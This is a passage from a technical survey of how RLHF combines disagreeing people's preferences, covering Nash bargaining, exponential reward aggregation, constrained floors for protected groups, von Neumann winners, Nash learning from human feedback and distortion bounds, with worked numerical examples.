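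This matters for language models because the set of possible answers includes gibberish and abuse. If party m's worst answer is worse than the plausible ones by a large amount D_m, its term in the logarithm of the product is approximately log D_m + u_m/D_m, where u_m is measured from a plausible answer. The rule then behaves like a utilitarian sum in which party m has weight 1/D_m, so a party with an especially strong aversion to some irrelevant answer would count for less. The data must also cover each party's worst answers well enough to estimate the zeros, whereas the utilitarian objective needs good coverage only of the best policy.

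Zhong and colleagues mention the reward under a reference policy as an alternative zero. This may be easier to defend, since each party would have to accept only changes that improve on the existing model for them. But there may be no such changes. If the reference gives X and Y equally often, its values are 0.55 and −0.25, and always giving either answer would make one party worse off. The constraint that everyone must gain is essential here, because the product of two losses is positive.

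Under a convexity assumption, Nash bargaining guarantees each of M parties at least 1/M of the largest gain it could get from any policy. Let g_m be party m's gain under the Nash policy, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, and let v_m be its gain under some other policy. If developers can mix the two policies, moving slightly towards the other one changes the logarithm of the product at a rate of Σ v_m/g_m − M. This rate can't be positive at the maximum, so Σ v_m/g_m is at most M. If the other policy is party m's favourite, v_m is the largest gain party m could get, and g_m is at least v_m/M.

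The proof requires mixtures, but Zhong and colleagues analyse deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. If X and Y are the only answers, each is the worst answer for one party, so the product of the parties' gains is 0 for both and the rule ranks them equally. Either answer leaves one party with no gain. The guarantee is also weak for a large population, since with 1,000 parties each is assured of only a thousandth of its largest gain.

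An experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) suggests that the choice of welfare function may matter little in practice. Participants gave utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules similar average ratings, and the most dissenting participants fared about equally well under each. Zhong and colleagues consider this a special case of one distribution of data, and object that the experiment ignored the role of zeros. Low zeros are another possible explanation, since they would make the Nash rule nearly utilitarian, but not the egalitarian rule.

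### Aggregating rewards with exponentials

Park and colleagues avoid the need for positive values by using a different family. They combine the parties' rewards for an answer into

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log((1/M) Σ_m exp(α r_m)),

and use the plain average when α = 0. As α approaches −∞, the result approaches the minimum, and as it approaches +∞, the maximum. Five of their six axioms are the same as before. The sixth, translation independence, replaces independence of common scale and says that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards must not change the choice.

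The Pigou–Dalton principle holds only when α is at most 0. With α = 1, rewards of 2 and 0 score 1.43, while an equal split of 1 and 1 scores 1. Positive values of α therefore favour whoever is already better off.

Translation independence doesn't solve the problem of choosing each party's zero point, because comparisons allow a different constant to be added to each party's rewards. With α = −1, X scores −0.09 and Y scores 0.10, so Y wins, but adding 2 to party 2's rewards for both answers makes X win. The rule also depends on the common unit of reward. With α = −0.2, X wins, but doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect as doubling α and makes Y win.

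Park and colleagues also give a version without the logarithm and say it has the same optimal policy. This is true when the developer can freely pick the top-scoring answer to each prompt. With a KL penalty, each answer's probability depends on how far apart the scores are, so the two versions lead to different policies.

A related method starts from richer feedback, in which each labeler reports a probability for every answer. Writing P_m(a) for party m's probability, the pooled probability of answer a is proportional to

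(Σ_m P_m(a)^α)^(1/α).

At α = 0 this becomes the geometric mean. Park and colleagues state that pooling probabilities this way is equivalent to combining rewards with Agg_α, provided that choices follow the extension of the BTL model to several answers and the parties' rewards share a lower bound. But a shared lower bound isn't enough. If one party gives two answers rewards of 0 and 1, another gives them 0 and 3, and α = −1, then pooling the probabilities gives the second answer a probability of 91%, while combining the rewards gives it 83%. The methods agree if each party's rewards are the logarithms of its probabilities, which fixes the zero of each party's reward scale. At α = 0 they agree wherever the zeros are set.

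### Fairness within each prompt or on average

The two versions of the Nash objective also take the product at different stages. The 2024 version multiplies the parties' gains on each prompt and then averages the products. The 2026 version averages each party's reward over prompts, adds C₀ to each average, and then multiplies the results.

Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has three possible answers. A useless answer gives both parties 0, and a balanced answer gives both 4. The third answer is one-sided. It favours party 1 on the first prompt, with rewards of 10 and 1, and party 2 on the second, with rewards of 1 and 10. On either prompt, the two parties' rewards multiply to 16 for the balanced answer and 10 for the one-sided answer, so the 2024 version gives the balanced answer on both prompts and each party averages 4. The 2026 version gives the one-sided answers, because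 each party then averages 5.5. This is true for any positive C₀.

Here fairness on each prompt leaves both parties 1.5 units worse off on average. That loss is hard to justify if both use the system for many kinds of questions, since each could accept some bad answers in return for better ones elsewhere. It may be justified if a single bad answer does lasting harm, or if the people a party represents differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a patient who gets a useless answer about medication doesn't benefit when another member of the same group gets an excellent answer about taxes.

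Averaging also makes how each party is treated depend on the mix of prompts. If the first prompt accounts for 90% of use, the 2026 version still gives the one-sided answers. Party 1 then averages 9.1 and party 2 averages 1.9, less than half of what balanced answers would give it. The 2024 version moves further from averaging in conversations, where it multiplies the parties' gains together at every turn.

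### Compromises and lotteries

A similar question arises within one prompt when the policy chooses at random. In the earlier three-answer example, each extreme answer is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the rest. A coin flip between the extremes gives everyone an expected reward of 1/2, the same as the compromise, so both have the same product. The compromise is the unique optimum in the 2026 version only because that version is limited to deterministic policies.

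If the compromise were worth only 0.45 to each half, the coin flip would be better for everyone in expectation. With C₀ = 1, the compromise would score 1.45² = 2.10, each extreme would score 2 × 1 = 2, and the coin flip would score 1.5² = 2.25. The restriction excludes the coin flip, even though it scores highest. It also suits language models poorly, because they normally sample their answers. Under the KL penalty, the best policy always keeps some randomness if the reference policy has any.

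A rule can still prefer the compromise if it scores each answer before averaging over the policy's random choices, as the formula of Park and colleagues does. With α = −1, each extreme answer scores 0.38, so a coin flip between them also scores 0.38, while the original compromise scores 0.5. Adding C₀ to each reward and multiplying the results separately for each answer has the same effect. Developers have to decide whether an equal chance of getting one's way is enough, or whether each answer must be acceptable to everyone. An equal chance may satisfy someone who asks many questions, but someone who asks once gets only one of the extremes.

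### Guaranteed minimums

Instead of choosing a point in a family of welfare functions, developers can promise one party a minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise a target population's reward r₁, with the usual KL penalty, subject to a floor on the average reward r₂ of a protected group:

average of r₂ under π ≥ J_min.

The solution has a familiar form. In the notation of the standard analysis, π(a|s) is proportional to

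π_ref(a|s) · exp(η(r₁(s,a) + λr₂(s,a))).

The multiplier λ is the weight on the protected group's reward. It is 0 if the best policy for the target population already meets the floor, J_min, which the developer chooses. Otherwise, the algorithm raises λ until the group's average reward reaches J_min.

In the earlier example with X and Y, suppose party 2 is the protected group, the reference gives each answer half the time, and η = 1. Without a floor, the policy gives X 71% of the time and party 2's expected reward is −0.40. A floor of −0.25, which is party 2's expected reward under the reference, lowers X's share to 50% and makes λ about 1.3. A floor of 0 lowers X's share to 14% and makes λ about 3.8. It also reduces party 1's expected reward to 0.23, from 0.74 without a floor. No policy can give party 2 more than 0.1, so a floor above that has no solution.

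A floor also depends on where the reward's zero is set. If party 2's rewards all rise by 1, its comparisons stay the same, but its reward under the unconstrained policy becomes 0.60, which easily meets a floor of 0. Latham and Moharrami therefore require J_min and r₂ to share a calibrated zero, which has to come from outside the comparisons. They also describe a floor on the group's improvement over the reference policy. Adding a constant to the group's rewards doesn't change this improvement, even if the constant varies by prompt. This floor is easier to apply, but its baseline includes any disadvantage the group already had under the reference policy, and it is still measured in units of the group's choice noise.

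Errors in the estimated rewards can cause the policy to miss the floor. Latham and Moharrami prove that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most the largest error in the group's estimated reward plus a term that shrinks as the search for λ continues. A cautious variant raises the floor by the possible error and then guarantees the original floor with high probability. If it can't find a policy that clears the higher floor, it reports this and stops. The target population loses more from the extra margin when λ is larger, so its loss is greatest where the two groups' interests conflict most.

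The guarantee covers only the average over a known distribution of prompts. A group whose average meets its floor can still get terrible answers to some questions, and its average can fall below the floor if the mix of questions changes. Several groups can each have a floor, but the theory then requires that some single policy strictly exceeds all of them. Raising a common floor to the highest level that some policy can meet gives the egalitarian rule.

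The paper's main experiment used about 74,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set that records which of two answers is safer and which is more helpful. The aim was to maximise safety while keeping helpfulness at or above a floor, set 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness score to the highest score possible with the two answers available. Average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and safety improved from −1.900 to −1.603. On about 7,000 test examples, helpfulness met the floor.

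The experiment shows that the multiplier method can hit a chosen score. It gives little evidence about protecting people, because helpfulness and safety are two criteria rather than two groups of people. The scores also come from the fitted reward models that the policy was built to satisfy, and Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that these scores don't measure true welfare.

### Keeping several policies

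If people can't agree on a welfare function, developers can prepare a small portfolio of policies that contains a good choice for every function under consideration. They can then show people how each party would fare under each policy, which may be easier to discuss than a value of α.

The three policies in the opening table show how small a portfolio can be. Scores can be compared across the family by taking the α-th root of the average of the parties' values raised to the power α. This gives the average at α = 1, the geometric mean as α approaches 0, and the minimum as α approaches −∞. Q alone achieves at least 82% of the best available score for every α up to 1. Its worst case is the utilitarian rule (α = 1), where it scores 4.5 against 5.5 for P. Adding P raises the guarantee to 86%, and the worst case is then the egalitarian end (α → −∞), where Q scores 3 against 3.5 for R.

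Each extra policy has to be trained, tested and maintained, and someone must still decide which one to deploy. A portfolio also depends on the parties' values being comparable. Adding 10 to all of party 2's values makes P the best policy for every α up to 1, so the portfolio shrinks from a range of seemingly reasonable compromises to P alone, the policy party 2 likes least.

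## Preferences that no reward can represent

A welfare function needs a reward for each party, and a reward ranks answers. If a party prefers A to B and B to C, any reward that fits those preferences also ranks A above C. If the party also prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and no reward fits them. Zhong and colleagues therefore give a second method, which works directly with the probability that each party prefers one answer to another.

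### Where cycles come from

A single person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone compares answers on accuracy, brevity and tone, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for tone, this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1969 psychology paper that reported cycles in individual choices. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call the existence of such cycles a long-standing research question.

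Cycles can also arise when every party is consistent. Suppose three parties rank the answers as follows:

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Parties 1 and 3 prefer answer A to answer B, parties 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and parties 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, a classic problem in voting theory.

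Here each party still has a reward, so developers can estimate the three rewards separately and apply a welfare function. If a first choice is worth 2, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0, then under the BTL model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53% of the time. Each answer's average reward is 1, so the utilitarian rule treats the answers as tied. But a party whose own preferences are cyclic has no reward to put into a welfare function. A group that counts as one party can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, because the members may disagree in the same way as the three parties above.

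### A lottery that nothing beats

For each prompt, a preference matrix records how every pair of answers compares. Zhong and colleagues define party m's entry for answers a and b as

N_m(a, b) = 2 · P_m(a beats b) − 1.

Answer a's margin over answer b is the probability that a wins minus the probability that it loses, so a 60% chance of winning is a margin of 0.2. The margin of b over a is the same number with the opposite sign, and an answer's margin over itself is 0. Averaging the parties' matrices of margins with equal weights gives a collective matrix N.

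A von Neumann winner is a lottery p over answers such that, for every other lottery q,

Σ_a Σ_b p(a) · q(b) · N(a, b) ≥ 0.

In other words, an answer drawn from p wins at least half the time against an answer drawn from q. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term as an alternative to the Condorcet winner, a single answer that beats every other one but often doesn't exist. Social choice theorists call the same lottery a maximal lottery, an idea that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984).

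A von Neumann winner always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a lottery, and the first player's payoff is the average margin. By the minimax theorem, each player has a lottery with the best possible worst case. The players have the same options and opposite payoffs, so the game is worth 0 to both, and such a lottery never loses on average.

Suppose the average margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. With a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A therefore gets 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, B gets 0.6/1.2 = 1/2 and C gets 0.2/1.2 = 1/6. The table shows how this lottery does against a rival that always gives the same answer:

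| Rival | Margin from playing A | From playing B | From playing C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1/2 × (−0.2) = −0.100 | 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.100 | 0 |
| Always B | 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067 | 0 | 1/6 × (−0.4) = −0.067 | 0 |
| Always C | 1/3 × (−0.6) = −0.200 | 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.200 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with all three rivals. A rival that mixes answers gets an average of these results, so it can only tie too.

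At least one party in the example must have preferences that no reward can represent, because the margins around the cycle add up to 1.2. A party that ranks the answers A, B, C has margins of 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, and no other ranking or BTL reward gives a higher sum.

Parties with consistent rankings can produce the same lottery from smaller margins. Suppose that, of twelve parties, three rank the answers A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. The margins are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which are the earlier ones multiplied by 5/6, so the lottery doesn't change. It gives A twice the probability of C, although only three parties rank A first and four rank C first, so the probabilities in a von Neumann winner need not be proportional to first choices.

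If one answer beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer. For example, if every party in the three-party Condorcet cycle ranks a new answer D second, D beats each of the other answers by two parties to one, so the von Neumann winner always gives D.

### Learning the lottery from a fixed set of comparisons

Zhong and colleagues estimate the lottery from party-indexed data in four steps, separately for each prompt:

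1. For each party and pair of answers, subtract b's wins from a's wins and divide by the number of comparisons. If there are none, use 0.
2. Average the parties' matrices with equal weights.
3. From each entry for two different answers, subtract an uncertainty term B(a, b).
4. Find the lottery with the best worst case in the resulting game, which is a standard linear programming problem.

For M parties, S prompts, A answers and a failure probability δ, the uncertainty term is

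B(a, b) = √(2 log(4MSA²/δ) / n_min(a, b)).

Here n_min(a, b) is the smallest number of times any party has compared a and b, or 1 if some party has never compared them. With 10 parties, one prompt, four answers and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.43 if n_min is 100 and 0.043 if n_min is 10,000.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lottery beats the learned one by an average margin of more than

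ε = 8A · log(4MSA²/δ) · √(C\*/n).

In this setting, C\* compares how often a pair appears in the data with how often it would come up if the von Neumann winner played against any possible rival. In the same example, 8 × 4 × log(12,800) is about 303, so for an error of 0.1 each party must supply C\* × (303/0.1)² comparisons, or about 9 million times C\*. If the data contain all six pairs equally often and one answer beats the other three, C\* is 6 and the requirement is about 55 million comparisons. The guarantee also covers each prompt separately, so with 1,000 equally common prompts the requirement is at least 1,000 times larger.

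Much of this number comes from how the proof simplifies its bounds. An earlier step shows that the error is at most twice an average of the uncertainty terms. With six equally common pairs, that step bounds the error at 0.1 with about 45,000 comparisons per party. Even this bound is loose, because the uncertainty term doesn't account for errors in different parties' margins cancelling when averaged.

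When no reward can represent the preferences, the data must include comparisons between the winning answers and every possible rival, because an untested rival might beat them. With rewards, good coverage of the best policy is enough.

Pessimism can even favour an untested answer. Suppose A always beats B, and nobody has compared C with either. The method subtracts the same large uncertainty from the margin of A over C and the margin of C over A, so both adjusted margins are equally low. Only C is sure not to lose to C, because it ties with itself. The strategy with the best worst case therefore plays A and C half the time each. Theorem 4.1 gives no guarantee here because C\* is infinite, but the example shows that developers would have to remove untested answers, including gibberish, before solving the game.

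The paper's simulation has one prompt, three answers (A, B and C) and two parties, and uses far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires. Party 1 supplies between 400 and 4,000 comparisons, and party 2 supplies twice as many. When the parties are weighted equally, A beats B by an average margin of 0.021, and both beat C easily. Pooling the comparisons gives party 2 twice the weight, so the pooled method chooses B and its error stays at 0.021 no matter how much data is added. According to the paper, the error of the pessimistic method falls towards zero.

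At 4,000 comparisons, the theorem's bound on the error is about 2.8 · √C\*, or 4.8 when all pairs are equally common. No margin can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. The uncertainty term is about 0.10, five times the margin between A and B, so the pessimistic method still gives B about 40% of the time and has an average error of about 0.008. Without that term, the equally weighted matrix would give A about 91% of the time, with an average error of about 0.002. The method's advantage over pooling therefore comes from equal weights rather than pessimism. The paper's own check also suggests that the uncertainty term is larger than necessary, since half of it covered the true margins in at least 99.4% of runs. The simulation doesn't test cycles either, because both parties have BTL rewards and the average matrix has a clear winner.

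### Answers that every party would replace

Zhong and colleagues also ask whether the learned lottery wastes probability on answers that everyone would give up for the same alternative. An answer b is Pareto-dominated if there is an answer a that no party likes less than b and at least one party likes more. Theorem 4.3 limits the probability of b to order √ε, where ε is the error in Theorem 4.1.

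The proof moves all of b's probability to a. If the learned lottery gives b with probability p(b), the new lottery beats it by at least p(b)² · N(a, b). Theorem 4.1 allows no lottery to win by more than ε, so

p(b) ≤ √(ε / N(a, b)).

With ε = 0.1 and an average margin of 0.4, this bound still allows the dominated answer to appear up to half the time. Reducing the limit to 10% requires an ε of 0.004, which takes 625 times as many comparisons. The bound is even weaker when the average margin is small, but the paper's theorem doesn't show this because the margin is included in a constant.

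The argument works only if replacing b with a never makes the lottery do worse against a third answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that every party is transitive in a strong sense: if a party prefers x to y, x must do at least as well as y against every other answer. Any party with a BTL reward meets this condition, but a party whose preferences merely have no cycles may not. If the three groups in the earlier Borda count example were one party, it would prefer a to b, even though b would beat c in 90% of comparisons and a would beat c in only 60%.

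The paper shows why the theorem needs a condition like this with an example in which every party always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time, but whichever answer it gives, all the parties prefer another. Every answer is therefore dominated, so no lottery could keep the probability of all dominated answers low. The Condorcet cycle doesn't cause this problem, because its parties are consistent and each answer is some party's favourite. The theorem therefore allows cycles that come from combining the parties' preferences, but it doesn't cover parties whose own preferences are cyclic.

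### Intensity of preference and minorities

Like pooling, averaging margins limits how much a strong preference can count. Suppose two parties each prefer A to B by 2 units of reward and a third prefers B to A by 6. Their margins for A are 0.76, 0.76 and −0.995, which average 0.18, so the von Neumann winner always picks A. But A's average reward is 0.67 lower than B's, so the utilitarian rule picks B. A lottery that no other lottery beats can therefore have a low average reward.

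This can't happen with one or two equally weighted parties. Zhong and colleagues show that if these parties have BTL rewards, the von Neumann winner matches the utilitarian choice. With two parties, this is because the party with the larger reward difference also has the larger margin.

The limit has advantages. Margins don't depend on where the zero of each party's reward is set, and no party can outweigh two others that firmly disagree with it. But a party still counts for less if it chooses carelessly, as it does under the utilitarian rule. A party that picks its preferred answer 70% of the time has a margin of 0.4, while one that picks it 95% of the time has a margin of 0.9.

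Keeping party labels also doesn't guarantee a compromise. In the earlier example, B is worth 1/2 to everyone and the two halves of the population have opposite preferences, so their preference matrices average to zero. Every lottery is then a von Neumann winner, including one that always gives A. With equal uncertainty about every pair, the pessimistic method would give each answer a third of the time. Maximizing Nash or egalitarian welfare would select B.

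Randomising usually doesn't protect minorities either, because the von Neumann winner splits probability among answers only when there is a cycle or a tie. If 51% of parties firmly prefer A to B, it always picks A, and the other 49% never get B. Because the method solves a separate game for each prompt, a permanent minority can lose on every prompt.

### One preference model for the whole population

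Nash learning from human feedback (Munos and colleagues) uses a single preference model for everyone. Given a prompt and two answers, the model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The method then trains toward a policy that no other policy beats on average. If the objective has no other terms, this policy is the von Neumann winner of the population's preference matrix.

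Munos and colleagues compare a reward-based policy with the Nash policy in an example with three answers, A, B and C, and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference about one pair of answers and is indifferent about the other pairs. The first type prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a pooled reward slightly favours A, so a policy that maximises this reward always gives A. The Nash policy gives A, B and C 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the reward-based policy switches entirely to B, while the Nash policy changes only slightly.

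A preference model also avoids a problem with the pooled reward, whose ranking can change with the mix of answers in the data. If there are enough comparisons of A with B to learn their margin, the preference model's estimate for that pair need not depend on how often C appeared.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for diverging from the initial model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly trains the current policy to beat a mixture of itself and the initial model. In the simplified setting they analyse, the final policy converges to the equilibrium, so developers don't need to store earlier versions. Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise text and compared them with a standard RLHF model, using another language model as the judge.

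Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use self-play to reach the same lottery, which they call the minimax winner. Their method samples several answers from the current policy, asks people or a preference model to compare them, and rewards each answer by the share of comparisons it wins. The method needs only one policy because the game is symmetric, so two players who start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule would remain identical.

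Swamy and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average of the policies is within 2 · Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner, where Reg(T) is the learning algorithm's total regret. If regret grows like √T, the error after 40,000 rounds is about 0.01, ignoring constants. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, their method consistently found the minimax winner, while a reward-based method always settled on a single behaviour.

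One argument against reward models also applies to the minimax winner. When the population is evenly split between two answers, a small estimation error can lead a reward-based policy to give one of them almost every time. The same error in a preference matrix would make the tie look like a 50.1% majority for one answer, and the minimax winner would then always give that answer.

Neither method uses party labels. If every party compares each pair equally often, averaging the parties' matrices gives the same result as pooling everyone's comparisons. The labels matter when some parties supply more data than others, as in the two-party simulation. Zhong and colleagues also analyse the error from a fixed set of comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues instead assume a known preference model, and Ye and colleagues (2024) extended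 the KL-penalised version to learning a preference model from fixed data, but for a single population.

### Letting the user choose among several answers

No method can guarantee that a single answer wins more than half the time against every rival. Cai and Zheng propose giving each user k answers and letting the user pick one. They prove that some policy then wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival that gives one answer, and that no method can guarantee a better rate in general. The guaranteed rate is 67% with two answers and 90% with nine.

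The policy is the equilibrium of a game in which k + 1 players each draw one answer from the same policy. A player wins if the user prefers its answer to all the others. By symmetry, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy. A rival facing k answers from the equilibrium policy is like a player who has switched, so it also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

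Drawing more answers from a Nash policy doesn't have the same effect. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy always gives A, and even a hundred copies of A win only 51% of the time against B. For k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives A about 50.5% of the time, so two draws include B about three-quarters of the time. If ties count in its favour, this policy wins 87.5% of the time against a rival that always gives A or always gives B. Under the guarantee, any answer that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users must have some chance of appearing.

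A system that could choose its answers as a set would offer A and B here. Cai and Zheng instead draw the answers independently from one ordinary policy, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k. Finding that policy may be difficult. They know of no general guarantee that self-play with more than two players converges to an equilibrium, and their own guarantee for a limited number of rounds requires storing earlier policies. They have not tested the proposal on language models.

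The theory also assumes that users, or software acting for them, reliably pick the best answer. Its preference models give each user a ranking or noisy rewards, so it covers disagreement between people but not a person whose own preferences are cyclic. It can't settle cases where everyone must share one answer, such as the text of a public policy. The guarantee is also weaker when users see fewer answers than the policy was trained to give. Cai and Zheng guarantee a winning rate of only 10% when a policy trained to give nine answers gives one, compared with 50% for the Nash policy.

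## How much comparisons reveal about welfare

A lottery that no other lottery beats can still have a low average reward, because comparisons show which answer people prefer more clearly than how much they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large this loss can be. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds a best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half the achievable utility. They let the number of people supplying comparisons grow without limit, so distortion measures the loss that remains without random error.

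In their model, each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability

σ(β(u(a) − u(b))).

Here β measures how reliably choices follow utility and is the same for everyone. The rewards in earlier sections correspond to β times utility. Utilities can differ between people in any way, and each person makes only a few comparisons, perhaps just one. The analysis covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers.

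### A population that looks indifferent

Suppose β = 5. A minority of 19.9% assigns utility 1 to answer A and 0 to every other answer. The remaining 80.1% assign 0 to A and 0.1 to every other answer. The minority picks A in 99.3% of its comparisons and the majority picks it in 37.8%, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another, because each person values them equally. Yet A's average utility is 0.199, while that of each other answer is 0.080.

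With one comparison per person, the data are coin flips whichever answer is the special one. If there are 100 answers, any method must therefore miss the special answer at least 99% of the time in some version of the problem, and the best average utility is then about 2.4 times what the method achieves. As the number of answers grows and the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards 0, the ratio approaches

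(β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person, even with infinitely many people. If each person makes several comparisons, a method might find A by detecting that the same people keep choosing it. Even then, the bound applies to any method that assigns a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority, where m is the number of answers. Both Nash learning and the pooled reward meet this condition when there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

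The factor increases with β, so more reliable choices make the worst case worse:

| β | Chance of picking an answer better by 0.1 | Chance of picking an answer better by 1 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.995% | 5.0 |

At β = 1, a preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability about nine times as far from 50%, so the shares of choices nearly reflect the strengths of preferences. At β = 10, it moves the probability only about twice as far, so many mild preferences can cancel a few strong ones that matter much more. As β grows without limit, choices become perfectly reliable and show only each person's ranking. Gölz and colleagues note that in this older, rankings-only setting, worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers.

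Noise in choices is therefore useful, but it also means that estimating differences in utility takes more comparisons, because even large differences barely change the shares when β is small. Adding more people can average out this noise, but it can't restore the lost information about the strength of preferences.

Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. This implies a β of about 4.6 and a factor of 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. With that factor, a policy can still lose 57% of the achievable average utility.

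The construction requires a lopsided population, with a few strong preferences on one side and many weak ones on the other. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) avoid the worst case by assuming such populations away. They replace the usual likelihood with a binary classification loss and prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, the resulting estimator ranks answers correctly by average utility without tracking individuals. In simulations with artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%. The assumptions concern symmetry in how people's utilities vary. Anonymous comparisons can't confirm them, because a symmetric population and a lopsided one can choose each answer in the same proportions.

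### From winning comparisons to average utility

Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves the lowest possible distortion. The proof uses a linear inequality. Let

L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

L is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is the slope of the straight line between its values at 0 and β. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

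To see why, suppose that u is at least v. The curve bends downwards above zero, so it lies below its tangent and the left side is at most βL(u − v). Replacing L by the smaller ℓ in front of v can only increase this bound. If u is less than v, the left side is at most βℓ(u − v) by the curve's symmetry, and replacing ℓ by L in front of u can only increase that bound.

The left side is a person's chance of preferring the first answer, minus one half. Since the right side is linear in the utilities, averaging over people turns it into a statement about average utility, however much those people disagree. Write W(π) for the average utility of the Nash policy and W(π\*) for that of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every rival, including the best policy, so

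0 ≤ β(L · W(π) − ℓ · W(π\*)).

Therefore, W(π\*)/W(π) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the factor above. At β = 5, L is 0.25 and ℓ is 0.0987, so the ratio is 2.5.

Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, it selects the answer with the highest Borda count, or average winning rate. The selected answer's winning rate is at least 50%, so the inequality limits how much better the average answer in the data can be. The best answer's winning rate is no higher than the selected answer's, so applying the inequality again limits how much better the best answer can be. The bound is therefore the square of the factor, or 6.4 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that with three or more answers, the true distortion exceeds the optimal factor and, for large β, is at least about β, twice the optimum.

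Leaderboards that rank language models by fitting one BTL model to users' votes have the same weakness. The top model can give users much less average utility than another model on the list.

### When the policy must stay near a reference model

When a KL limit keeps the learned policy close to a reference policy, distortion is measured against the best policy within that limit. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, because the proof requires only that the learned policy and the policies it is compared with come from the same closed, convex set. The guarantee also holds for Nash learning with a KL penalty, if the learned policy is compared only with policies no further from the reference than it is. A policy can therefore have both low distortion and low utility, since a tight limit around a poor reference excludes every good policy.

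For RLHF, the limit can be disastrous. The example of Gölz and colleagues has three answers, and with β = 10 it can take this form:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly everyone prefers c to both other answers. Answer a wins 0.022% of its comparisons with c, and b wins slightly more often, 0.025%, because the tiny minority nearly always picks b. If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards depend almost entirely on comparisons with c, so b gets a higher reward than a.

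This does no harm if the policy can choose c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and splits its probability between a and b. A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy move freely between a and b but not put much probability on c. RLHF then puts nearly all the probability on b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, even though a has an average utility of 0.1. The loss in such examples grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large for any β. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, because the two methods produce the same policy in this setting.

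RLHF can do better than these results suggest. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the reference model produces. They analyse RLHF that clips very high or low fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative range of penalties, distortion is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst failures by collecting comparisons between answers drawn from the reference model, a step that Nash learning doesn't require.

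### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A policy can do well on average for a population and still do poorly for some groups within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal factor to every group on a list fixed in advance. Their policy can vary its responses according to which groups a user belongs to. For each group, the guarantee compares the policy with the best single lottery for that group.

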